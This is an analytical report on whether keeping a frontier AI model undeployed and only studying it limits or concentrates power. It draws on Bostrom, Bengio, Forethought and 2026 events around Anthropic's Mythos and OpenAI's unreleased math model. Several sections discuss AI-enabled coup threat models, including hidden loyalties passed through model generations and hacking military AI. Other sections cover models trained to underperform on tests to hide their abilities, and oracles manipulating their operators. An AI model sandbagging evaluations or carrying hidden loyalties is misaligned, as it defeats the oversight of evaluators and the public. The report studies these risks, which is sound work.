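λ is positive only if what the leader already knows helps it learn more. Most scientific and strategic knowledge won't do this directly. For example, knowing how to make a cheaper battery can earn the leader money, but it doesn't show the leader how to make an even cheaper one. Capability knowledge is the most likely to lead to further knowledge, because a better model may contain more worth learning, including how to build the next model.

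A single capability insight gives a developer only a temporary lead. According to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to between a third and a tenth of the previous year's amount. A developer that finds a way to train models with half the computing is therefore between three and a half and seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been. After that, rivals will have found equivalent savings, and the lead will be gone unless the developer has found something else in the meantime. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly distinguishes one lucky discovery from recursive self-improvement, which it says requires each system in a series to help make the next improvement larger or less laborious.

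Studying a model could supply such knowledge, since Olah thought interpretability would probably speed up AI progress. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he also expected models to become easier to interpret as they improved, up to about human level, because stronger models seemed to have clearer concepts. Beyond that level, he thought their concepts would still be clear but increasingly alien. If he is right, a leader that only studies its model would find the model harder to learn from just as it began to know more than people do. Hubinger thought AI helpers might limit this difficulty, though the leader would then have to trust them.

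Cunningham and eight other economists give a condition for AI progress to speed itself up. It depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency makes new improvements arrive E% faster, with the same number of researchers and computers. If E is below 1, improvements arrive faster, but by a smaller percentage than efficiency has risen, so efficiency's growth rate falls. If E is above 1, the growth rate rises even without more researchers or computers, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

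E is a sum of separate feedback loops. In the first, past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help with research. The second loop's strength is the effect of better algorithms on the model's capability multiplied by the effect of a more capable model on the speed of research, so the loop is weak if either effect is small. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the strength of the first loop alone has been well below 1, because ideas get harder to find.

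E and λ are closely related, although neither Sytsma nor Cunningham and colleagues connect them. Imagine two developers with equal resources and no access to each other's work. If A grows at a rate g and the leader is ahead by x, its growth rate differs from its rival's by about g(E − 1)x. Subtract the rate d at which the rival catches up by imitation, and

λ ≈ g(E − 1) − d.

When E is below 1, λ is negative even if nothing leaks, because the leader reaches the harder discoveries first and slows down. It stays the same number of months ahead, like Kokotajlo's first car, but each month represents less progress. If efficiency triples every year, g is about 1.1, and with d = 0.14 the lead grows only if E exceeds roughly 1.13. This is only a rough guide, because the formula treats algorithmic efficiency as the whole of Sytsma's technology gap.

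Cunningham and colleagues estimate that E is currently below 1. They calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require AI research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Based on engineers' reported speedups from AI, productivity has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents launched, and that figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

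### Most of the evidence comes from running models

The 9% figure and most other measures of AI speeding up AI research describe engineers who work with running AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the company's move from chatbots that produced code snippets to agents that write and edit entire files. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, up from less than 1% in February, but reported no sustained doubling of its pace. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. A chart from an OpenAI report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

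A developer that only studies its model gets none of this help from it, so we can't use the figures to estimate λ for such a developer. It would need another loop, in which a better model gives people more insight and that insight helps them build a better model. Nobody seems to have measured either link. The first may well be weak, since people can read so little of what a model knows, and the second would then have to be strong.

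The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides some evidence about the second link. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, or about 4.4% faster each time on average. Most of these improvements are methods that people understand and can reuse, so capability knowledge in this form can add up to large gains. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work. The contributors it interviewed said most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. A developer that could read in its model which ideas were worth trying might therefore save most of that effort, but no one has shown that a model contains this information in readable form.

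METR also gave the task to six AI models, starting from an already highly optimised version. The models made only small contributions with budgets of up to $10,000. Running a model doesn't guarantee rapid progress either, at least when people have already found most of the easy improvements. But the contest is small and its methods are public, whereas a frontier developer works on much larger models and may have better agents.

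Even a developer that learned a great deal would have to test what it learned. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing on final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% on experiments. Insight might reduce the number of failed experiments, but the developer would still have to run some experiments, and without income from its model it would have to pay for them in another way. Secrecy could also slow its research. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that shared methods and results spare researchers from repeating one another's work. A secretive developer can still read what others publish, but it loses the advances outsiders might have made by building on its discoveries.

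Even if a developer overcame all this, its lead might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Progress could speed up in writing code and optimising algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, but not in medicine or manufacturing, where good data may be scarce. λ would then be positive for AI research, while the developer's lead in everything else grew slowly or faded.

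## Whether keeping a model undeployed removes or moves the risk

Even if a lead lasts only two years, its holder can use it during that time. The danger to everyone else depends on who the holder is and whether anyone can stop them. Writers on AI safety noticed this problem early but usually mentioned it only in passing, because they were mainly trying to prevent very capable AI systems from doing harm of their own accord.

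### Oracles and the people who question them

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares several types of advanced AI. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out one command at a time, and a sovereign pursues broad goals without waiting for instructions. He thinks an oracle would be the easiest to confine, but confinement wouldn't make it much less useful to its operator. Someone could ask an oracle how to do what a genie would do and then follow its instructions, or ask it for a genie's source code.

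Bostrom warns that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would be "a source of immense power" and could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. The operator might have no right to that power and might not use it for the common good. If the system itself were the only danger, he would rank an oracle as safer than a genie, and a genie as safer than a sovereign. The danger from users complicates this ranking, because an oracle serves whoever asks the questions, while designers could in principle build a sovereign that gave no person or group special influence over the outcome.

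Bostrom's warning is about a system far more intelligent than people in every field, so it may not apply to today's frontier models. It is also brief. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper on oracles from the Oxford institute he led, has only half a sentence on the possibility that oracles' owners might use them "in selfish or destructive ways". The rest of its introduction is about whether people could contain an unfriendly AI.

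Bostrom mentions two possible safeguards. A project could adopt a protocol that sets which questions its operators ask, in what order, and how they report and share the answers. Or its designers could try to build an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would have catastrophic consequences.

A protocol restrains the operator only if somebody else can enforce it. Microscope AI doesn't rely on the model's outputs, so with good enough tools, people could extract knowledge that the model would have declined to give them. The strictest study-only strategy therefore offers the most protection against the AI but bypasses the model's ability to refuse, which is a safeguard against its owner.

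The book also considers a sponsor who can't trust the project's scientists and programmers. Bostrom recommends background checks and several independent monitors, though he notes that these can hinder creativity and slow the work. But if the sponsor plans to misuse the knowledge, a disloyal employee may be the public's best protection, and screening makes it less likely that the project employs one.

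### A system designed to understand and not to act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a newer relative of the oracle. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system would pursue no goals in the world and keep no memory between questions. Using it would count as a study-only strategy as long as only people acted on its answers.

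The design is meant to prevent people from losing control of AI by accident. Bengio and colleagues say that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse", and describe how a bad actor might turn the system into an agent for military or economic purposes without changing the model's weights. The bad actor would ask how to achieve a goal, such as building a dangerous new weapon, then report the result of each action and ask for the next one.

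Their main concern about this loop is that people could lose control of the resulting agent. But the loop also works if a person carries out every step. Although no AI system would then act by itself, an organisation could still follow a plan that its staff couldn't have devised. The organisation would move at the speed of its staff, who would at least have the chance to object.

Bengio and colleagues suggest technical guardrails, security around the system, and law as remedies. Another copy of Scientist AI would serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an answer or action would break any plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocking it if the chance was too high. If the owner writes the rule and decides how much risk to accept, the guardrail restrains staff and intruders but not the owner, so only the law would remain as a check on the owner. The researchers also intend the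 system to help people build more capable AI safely, so its owner would gain capability knowledge even by using it as they propose.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a much fuller account of the danger from people. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Their main concern is that one person or a small group could use it to take over a country. A general might do so by force, or an elected leader might gradually remove every check on their own power. They identify three risk factors.

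- **An AI workforce loyal to one leader.** Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would no longer need their consent.
- **Secret loyalties.** A chief executive could order an AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass it on until an army deployed systems that secretly served the executive.
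- **Exclusive access to powerful capabilities.** If only a few people could use the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, their opponents would struggle to keep them in check.

All three depend on AI becoming much more capable than it was in 2025. According to Forethought, the first two also depend on institutions such as governments and armies deploying AI, but exclusive access is dangerous even if they don't.

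The report doesn't apply these factors to study-only strategies, but we can infer that such a strategy weakens the first two and leaves the third in place. A model that never acts can't replace soldiers or carry a hidden loyalty into a ministry. The developer also has to rely on people to build its next model, and they might notice if someone tampered with it. But whoever controls the undeployed model still has exclusive access to what people can learn from it.

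This holds only if the developer limits itself to studying the model. If it uses the model internally as a workforce, all three factors can develop without a public release. Forethought thinks automation could eventually leave a few senior people in control of a vast AI workforce, with no human researchers left to object.

An undeployed model can also add to the risk from deployed ones. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says it is "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough for a head of state to stage a coup. He thinks the most obvious use of that access would be to get advice on deploying loyal AI throughout critical institutions. A holder could therefore keep its best model undeployed, learn from it how to hide a loyalty in another model or win a political fight over military robots, and then deploy the other model. A study-only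 rule that covers only the best model wouldn't prevent this.

Forethought describes four ways to use military AI in a coup, and a study-only strategy affects them differently. Two require the army to deploy systems that obey the plotter, either openly or in secret, so they need a model other than the hidden one. In the third, AI designs and manufactures weapons so quickly that the plotter has a private army before anyone can react. Without AI labour, this would again take many people and a long time.

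The fourth is to hack the army's AI systems. If one company's AI had designed most of them, they might share a few vulnerabilities. A small group that learned of one from its own model might disable enough of the army to take over without deploying anything itself. This looks like the most direct route to a coup for a group that only studies its model, but it requires the army to have replaced many of its soldiers with AI, which no country has yet done.

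### What non-deployment removes, leaves and worsens

The entries in this table are inferences about a holder that genuinely limits itself to study.

| Risk | Effect of not deploying | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals or hostile states use the model | Mostly removes it | They can't query it, though they might steal it |
| A leader replaces soldiers and officials with the model | Removes it while the policy lasts | The model does no work in any institution |
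| The model carries a secret loyalty into an army | Mostly removes it | The model never gets there, but the holder might learn how to hide loyalties in others |
| The holder uses private knowledge against rivals or opponents | Leaves it | People can act on an insight without running the model |
| The holder changes its mind and deploys the model | Leaves it | The weights still exist, and deployment may take others by surprise |
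| Others have no comparable tool | Worsens it | They can't use the model to defend themselves |
| The public doesn't know what the model can do | Worsens it | No outside users are there to find out |
| Everyone relies on a few readers | Worsens it | Nobody else can check what they found or left out |

The benefits of keeping a model undeployed depend on the holder continuing to hold back, and the holder can usually change course faster than others can respond. A developer that had studied a model for a year could start running a million copies as soon as it had enough computers. Its rivals would then face an AI workforce they hadn't known was possible.

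Lack of access does the most harm when attack and defence use the same knowledge. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it. If only the owner can use the model, the bank depends on the owner to report the flaw. Similarly, a political party with a superhuman strategist has an advantage over a party without one, even if nobody breaks the law. Forethought argues that if everyone had these capabilities, different groups could keep one another in check.

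How much the public knows about an undeployed model depends on what its developer chooses to disclose. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because the model was skilled at hacking. According to Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), the company also published a detailed account of the model and briefed the government. A developer can therefore withhold a model without hiding what it can do, though outsiders would have trouble confirming its account or noticing what it omitted. Some laws now require developers to report on models they use only internally, but a developer that wanted an advantage would have good reason to reveal as little as the law allowed.

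Forethought suggests that leaders could train a model to underperform on tests to hide its abilities from evaluators. Someone who kept a model only for study wouldn't need to do this if nobody outside ever tested it.

The readers also have power over the holder. A minister who funds the study of a secret model has to trust specialists to report what they find in it. They might exaggerate a weak finding, keep a valuable one to themselves, or steer policy by choosing what to report. Bostrom warns that even the operator of an oracle could be in great danger, since a sufficiently clever system might manipulate the people who question it. He suggests running several differently built oracles, keeping them from communicating, and showing people an answer only when they all agree. Separate teams of readers could similarly check one another. This would help the holder avoid mistakes, but it wouldn't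 help people outside the project, who wouldn't see the reports.

### People as a check on the holder

The strongest argument that a study-only strategy reduces the danger is that people still have to act on the knowledge, so studying a model doesn't remove the human obstacles to seizing power. Davidson points out that leaders who want to dismantle a democracy currently need a broad coalition, so they have to offer reasons their supporters can accept. He also thinks American soldiers would be very reluctant to help a president stage a coup, because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

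The people who study a model can also report an illegitimate plan. Suppose each person who understands the plan has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18% for 10 people and 87% for 100. The leaks that shorten the exclusive window therefore protect the public, and the protection grows with the number of people who know.

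The estimate for 100 people is probably too high for a carefully run project. A holder would recruit people who shared its aims, and once most of them had stayed silent, the rest might find it harder to speak up. The holder could also divide the work so that 100 people study the model but only 10 know what the findings are for.

A coup may also need fewer participants than it seems. On AXRP, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the military that they have already won. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that resistance would be dangerous. Davidson thinks a tenth of the military could win this way even if most of the others opposed the coup, as long as those opponents didn't know that their colleagues felt the same. Knowing which commanders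 would hesitate, or which announcement they would believe, could help a small group do this. There is no evidence that a model contains such knowledge in a form people could extract, but if one did, the need for a large staff would be less of a safeguard.

Plotters without AI labour would have to do their own hacking, propaganda and surveillance. Forethought's most alarming scenarios involve millions of AI workers that run around the clock and never refuse an order. Without them, most of the scenarios would unfold more slowly and be easier to notice, though some would still be possible.

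Wide release is also dangerous, because it would give terrorists and hostile states the same capabilities as everyone else. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as a more important risk than terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he says he hasn't compared them in depth. He argues that very few people want to kill everyone and most powerful people have an interest in stopping them, while many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI by default. His argument is plausible for weapons that take rare skill and equipment to use, but less persuasive for hacking, since many criminals would use a model that could break into banks.

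Forethought recommends against a single actor having exclusive access to a dangerous capability. It also says that if nobody is supposed to have access, the safeguards must be impossible to get around, because otherwise one actor could gain exclusive access. A study-only strategy doesn't meet that standard, since the people studying the model can already get at the knowledge. Besides secrecy and public release, a developer can share dangerous capabilities with a limited group that can monitor how each member uses them.

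### A company or a government as the only holder

A government can usually keep a secret better than a company. It can prosecute people who reveal classified information, and it doesn't have to tell investors how it spent their money. GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for two decades after outsiders published the same ideas.

A government also has some power over what private parties do with their discoveries. American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they can't normally classify something a company learned by itself. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts that information regardless of who discovers it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security.

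If a company relies on secrecy and never applies for a patent, the government has no application on which to impose a secrecy order. But a rival that rediscovers a government secret and tries to patent it may receive such an order. The order wouldn't make the knowledge exclusive again, since the rival would still have it, but it would slow its spread to others.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. It gave about 50 organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing, so it did not keep the model only for internal study. But until Anthropic reported the flaws, it presumably had a large amount of strategic knowledge that others lacked. Some of that knowledge may not have been exclusive for long. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators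 can agree* mentions a demonstration that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws, though detecting a flaw that has already been announced may be easier than finding it first.

At first, Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos. The Next Web calls it highly unusual for a private company to limit access to something the government had come to depend on. OpenAI instead offered a less capable security model to thousands of vetted defenders. Its choice implied that restricting access to a few large organisations would leave many others exposed.

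Parts of the American government took different positions. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in mid-April that the White House was nevertheless discussing how to deploy Mythos within the federal government. By the end of the month, the National Security Agency had access, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 organisations. Officials cited the danger of misuse and said Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without reducing the government's access.

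On 12 June, the government went further and banned foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and a version of it with more safeguards, Fable 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) calls this the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to then. In response, Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Two weeks later, the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union was offered access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

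The episode showed that a government can quickly stop a company from sharing a model. Doing so makes exclusivity worse, because outsiders lose access while the company's own American staff can still learn from the model. Chatham House makes the related criticism that restricting models just before release doesn't slow or control frontier development.

A developer that only studied its model would have no foreign customers and no release to delay, so the government would have less to restrict. The government might still have some influence over the developer's staff. The June ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and a similar order could remove many of the specialists who study the model. But it would also leave fewer people able to object to how the developer used the findings.

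Companies and governments have different powers to misuse what they know, since a company has no army and no authority to arrest people. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He says this is because the weapons need soldiers, whom the state trains, and because the state buys from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire. A developer that only studied its model would also lack soldiers, but it might not need to conspire with other companies if nobody else had comparable knowledge. Davidson adds that the few companies that helped to overthrow governments were mostly rich American firms operating in very poor countries.

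A head of state who gained exclusive knowledge could use it alongside their existing power over the police, the tax authorities and the army. Davidson considers executive coups more plausible than military coups in established democracies. In an executive coup, elected leaders dismantle the checks on their power from within, and Davidson cites Venezuela as the clearest example. Forethought warns that bringing all frontier AI development into a single government project would leave fewer independent groups able to evaluate or resist it, and that the project's lead could last for many years.

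However, democratic governments face checks that companies don't. In the Anthropic dispute, a federal court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against the company in March 2026 and found that they were meant to punish it for refusing the contract. Voters can also remove a government, whereas most people affected by a company have no vote in how it is run. These checks weaken when the knowledge is secret, because courts can rule only on cases that someone brings and voters can't hold leaders to account for a programme they haven't heard of.

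A company that alone held the knowledge might be less dangerous than a government that did, as long as the government knew about it and didn't need the company's help. Anthropic's experience suggests that a government can come to need that help early. Some officials wanted to use Anthropic's model Mythos even while others were trying to blacklist the company, and a company that a government depends on has some protection from that government.

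Such a company can also restrain the government by attaching conditions to its help, as Anthropic did over weapons and surveillance. According to Chatham House, a directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. If developers give up those limits to keep their contracts, a government could combine their private knowledge with its own legal authority and force, and the developers would no longer restrain how it used them.

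## Sharing the insights: publication, staged disclosure and shared profits

A developer that alone can study a model could publish its findings, tell the people most at risk first, or keep the findings and give away part of the profit. In each case it would still have the model and could keep learning things that others can't. No developer is known to have tried any of these with a model it reserved purely for study. The nearest cases are an OpenAI model that produced mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Staff used both by running them and reading their outputs.

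### Hundreds of papers from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, apparently one it had started training on 28 August. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

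Anyone may read and reuse the manuscripts. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came with formal versions of many proofs and abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. OpenAI withheld the model, its name, the prompts and the computing time spent on each problem, so it kept the means of producing more such manuscripts.

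Many of the answers had not been checked. A computer can check a proof step by step if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error in an argument that the other two reused, and it revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, and some to contain possibly serious errors.

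Quality is also uneven. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. One mathematician called some of the texts AI slop, while another noted that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than OpenAI's previous batch, ten results released around the start of August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in that batch used ideas from recent papers without crediting them properly.

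Even when Lean confirms that a proof is correct, readers may not understand why its conclusion follows. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge also found that the Lean code in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but someone who studied the paper would be studying a proof that no computer had checked.

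In this report's terms, a proof that nobody understands isn't yet extracted insight. Mathematicians have to extract it themselves, and those Infobae cites expect this to take months or years. OpenAI has promised money for workshops and conferences. Meanwhile, its own staff can ask the model to explain a proof or apply it elsewhere, so they presumably keep some advantage even over people who have read every manuscript.

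### Advisers without a veto

OpenAI made these decisions with advice from mathematicians. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 27 Fields Medal winners signed a letter objecting to how AI companies were using open problems. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It has nine unpaid members and no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that, apart from confidentiality requirements, the members signed nothing that limits what they say publicly.

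AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the group fears a two-tier system in which the companies leave everyone else behind. If companies continue, AGMAI wants them to release significant results as soon as possible, in archives they don't control, with the prompts and the estimated cost. It also wants them to fund the work of understanding the results by giving money to existing non-profit bodies, which would decide how to spend it.

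OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published the results within weeks and gave the number of problems attempted, but it used its own GitHub repository, withheld the prompts and kept testing problems on private models. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) said that OpenAI had ignored the central premise of the advice, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

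Consulting the group also created some confusion about what its members had approved, because advice on how to publish a proof is easily mistaken for confirmation that the proof is right. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the advisers had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times said they hadn't endorsed them.

OpenAI was less open when it announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's work on two of them. The third was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is logically sound, and OpenAI gave it only to a committee of five physicists. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model had produced the proof on 9 September. On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied and published the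 Lean code. It still withheld the written proof, which its members said they did not "claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The written proof came out in late November, about two and a half months after the model produced it.

The committee says it wanted to check an important claim before distributing it, but this reason is weaker because OpenAI had already announced the claim. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist who writes a critical blog, argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the delay mainly kept experts from challenging a misleading announcement. He denies that the proof meets the terms of the million-dollar prize for this part of the problem. Edward Witten, who helped write those terms, calls the proof a very important milestone. Whoever is right, outsiders had only a press release to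 judge for the first two weeks and only a million lines of code for the next two.

### What publication gives to rivals

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness as several separate choices, including whether a developer shares its science (the methods by which it builds AI) and whether it discloses its capabilities (what its systems can do). Bostrom argues that sharing science would narrow the gap between competitors. This would make any single project less likely to monopolise advanced AI, but it would also give the leader less room to slow down for safety. Openness about capability might have a similar effect, though Bostrom is less sure of this.

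The manuscripts don't fit neatly into Bostrom's scheme, because they report research done by an AI system rather than research on how to build one. They contain little about how OpenAI trained the model, so by his reasoning, publishing them should help OpenAI's rivals catch up much less than publishing the training method would. A few may still contain capability knowledge, since the release includes improvements to important algorithms.

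The release does reveal capability, and rivals can respond to that without learning any methods. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI, for example, says it began using its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that include Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It then spent millions of dollars on computing.

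This puts a holder that wants exclusive power at a disadvantage when it publishes, though the disadvantage can't be seen from the papers' content. For everyone else, it is one of the main benefits of publication, along with the knowledge itself. But the holder decides what to publish and when, so it can release the theorems that win it prestige and keep anything that would help a competitor.

### Telling defenders first

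Publication works better for theorems than for software flaws, because a flaw is most useful to attackers between when they learn of it and when users install a fix. Staged disclosure means giving such knowledge first to those who can defend against its misuse, and later to others. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing with the flaws that Mythos Preview could find.

Anthropic said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

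The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic kept the weights and provided up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay. They could use the model only for defence, on their own systems and on open-source code, and Anthropic asked them to share what they learned. It also gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

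Organisations outside the programme received much less. If Anthropic found a flaw in a piece of software, it told whoever maintained that software, but the maintainer couldn't use the model to look for other flaws. The public was to learn the details once a fix existed, or at the latest 135 days after Anthropic reported the flaw.

The results so far support the idea, at least where the defender has enough staff. Mozilla said that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found. But when Anthropic announced the project, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws it had discovered. An AI system can find flaws faster than people can check the reports, write fixes and get millions of users to install them.

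The delay matters because somebody else may find the same flaw in the meantime. Suppose Anthropic reports 1,000 flaws, maintainers fix each after three months, and others rediscover a given flaw at a rate of r a year. The share that someone else finds before the fix is

1 − exp(−r × 0.25).

Before AI could search for flaws, RAND found that others discovered about 6% of the flaws in one stockpile each year. At that rate, others would find 15 of the 1,000 in time. At a rate of 1 per flaw per year, they would find 221. Releasing a fix also reveals the flaw, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and then attack anybody who hasn't updated.

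Once most users have installed a fix, the flaw is worth little to anyone, including Anthropic. Staged disclosure therefore removes the strategic value of the knowledge instead of spreading it. This makes it a better safeguard against a powerful holder of the knowledge than publication usually is, but only when the weakness can be fixed. A bank can repair its software, but there is no similar fix for a voter whom a campaign has learned to persuade, or for a government whose next move a rival can predict.

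Staged disclosure also requires somebody to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic used its own criteria, as there was no agreed framework. Its choice is easy to justify, because a flaw in Windows or Linux affects billions of people and the maintainers can fix it for everyone. But a regional hospital or a foreign power company had to hope that its suppliers were on the list. A state that needs an American company's permission to search its own infrastructure for weaknesses has lost some control over its defence. Several launch partners, including Amazon and Google, were also investors in Anthropic. They run so much of the world's software that their inclusion doesn't show favouritism, but a public body would probably have had to explain the same choice.

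A longer list of partners would have created more ways for access to leak. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorised people had already reached the model through a contractor. Glasswing also only partly follows Forethought's advice to share powerful capabilities among several parties, because Anthropic could withdraw a partner's access and no partner could see what Anthropic itself asked the model.

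### Sharing the money instead

A holder that thinks disclosure is too dangerous, or gives away too much, could keep its knowledge and share the profits from it. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of world output. The promise is best made before anyone knows who will earn such profits, because a company that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning them gives up little by promising to share them. It may also gain goodwill from the public and its own staff.

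The report illustrates the clause with a schedule of marginal rates, like income tax bands. A company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output. It owes 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

Take world output as $100 trillion, so that payments begin at $100 billion of profit. A company that earned $200 billion would owe only $1 billion. One that earned $5 trillion, far more than any company ever has, would owe

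0.01 × $900 billion + 0.20 × $4,000 billion = $809 billion.

This is 16% of its profit, or about $100 for every person in the world. It would transform the budgets of many poor countries. The company would keep the other $4.19 trillion, along with the model and everything it had learned, and would still decide what to study next.

The clause does not limit control because it applies only to profit, and a holder can gain other things from private knowledge. A government that used an insight to enter a rival's networks would owe nothing because it would earn no profit. A company could spend its gains on laboratories, computers or political influence before they appeared as profit. Payment also comes after the holder has become rich, when recipients would find it hardest to enforce the promise. A country that depended on the money might hesitate to criticise the company that sent it.

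More recent proposals include sharing more than money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that countries could share: resources for building AI, such as computing power; access to AI systems; and financial proceeds. Resources and access would let recipients do things the holder hadn't chosen for them, which money alone might not, but they could also spread dangerous capabilities. A study-only strategy rules out sharing access to the model, though the holder could still give every country its findings, such as a new drug target, free of charge. Recipients would then depend on the holder to ask the questions that mattered to them, and it might never ask about a disease that is rare in its own country.

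### Why insights are hard to sell

It is hard to spread knowledge by selling it to those who can use it. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in his 1962 paper *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

Suppose a developer learns from its model how to make a battery without lithium, and offers to sell the method to a manufacturer for $50 million. The manufacturer can't tell whether the method is worth that much without knowing what it is, but once the developer explains it, the manufacturer can use it without paying. A patent solves this by giving the developer a right to the method that lasts after it is disclosed, but it also makes the method public, and theorems and forecasts can't be patented. The developer could ask the manufacturer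 to sign a confidentiality agreement first, but companies are often reluctant to sign one in case they are already working on the same idea.

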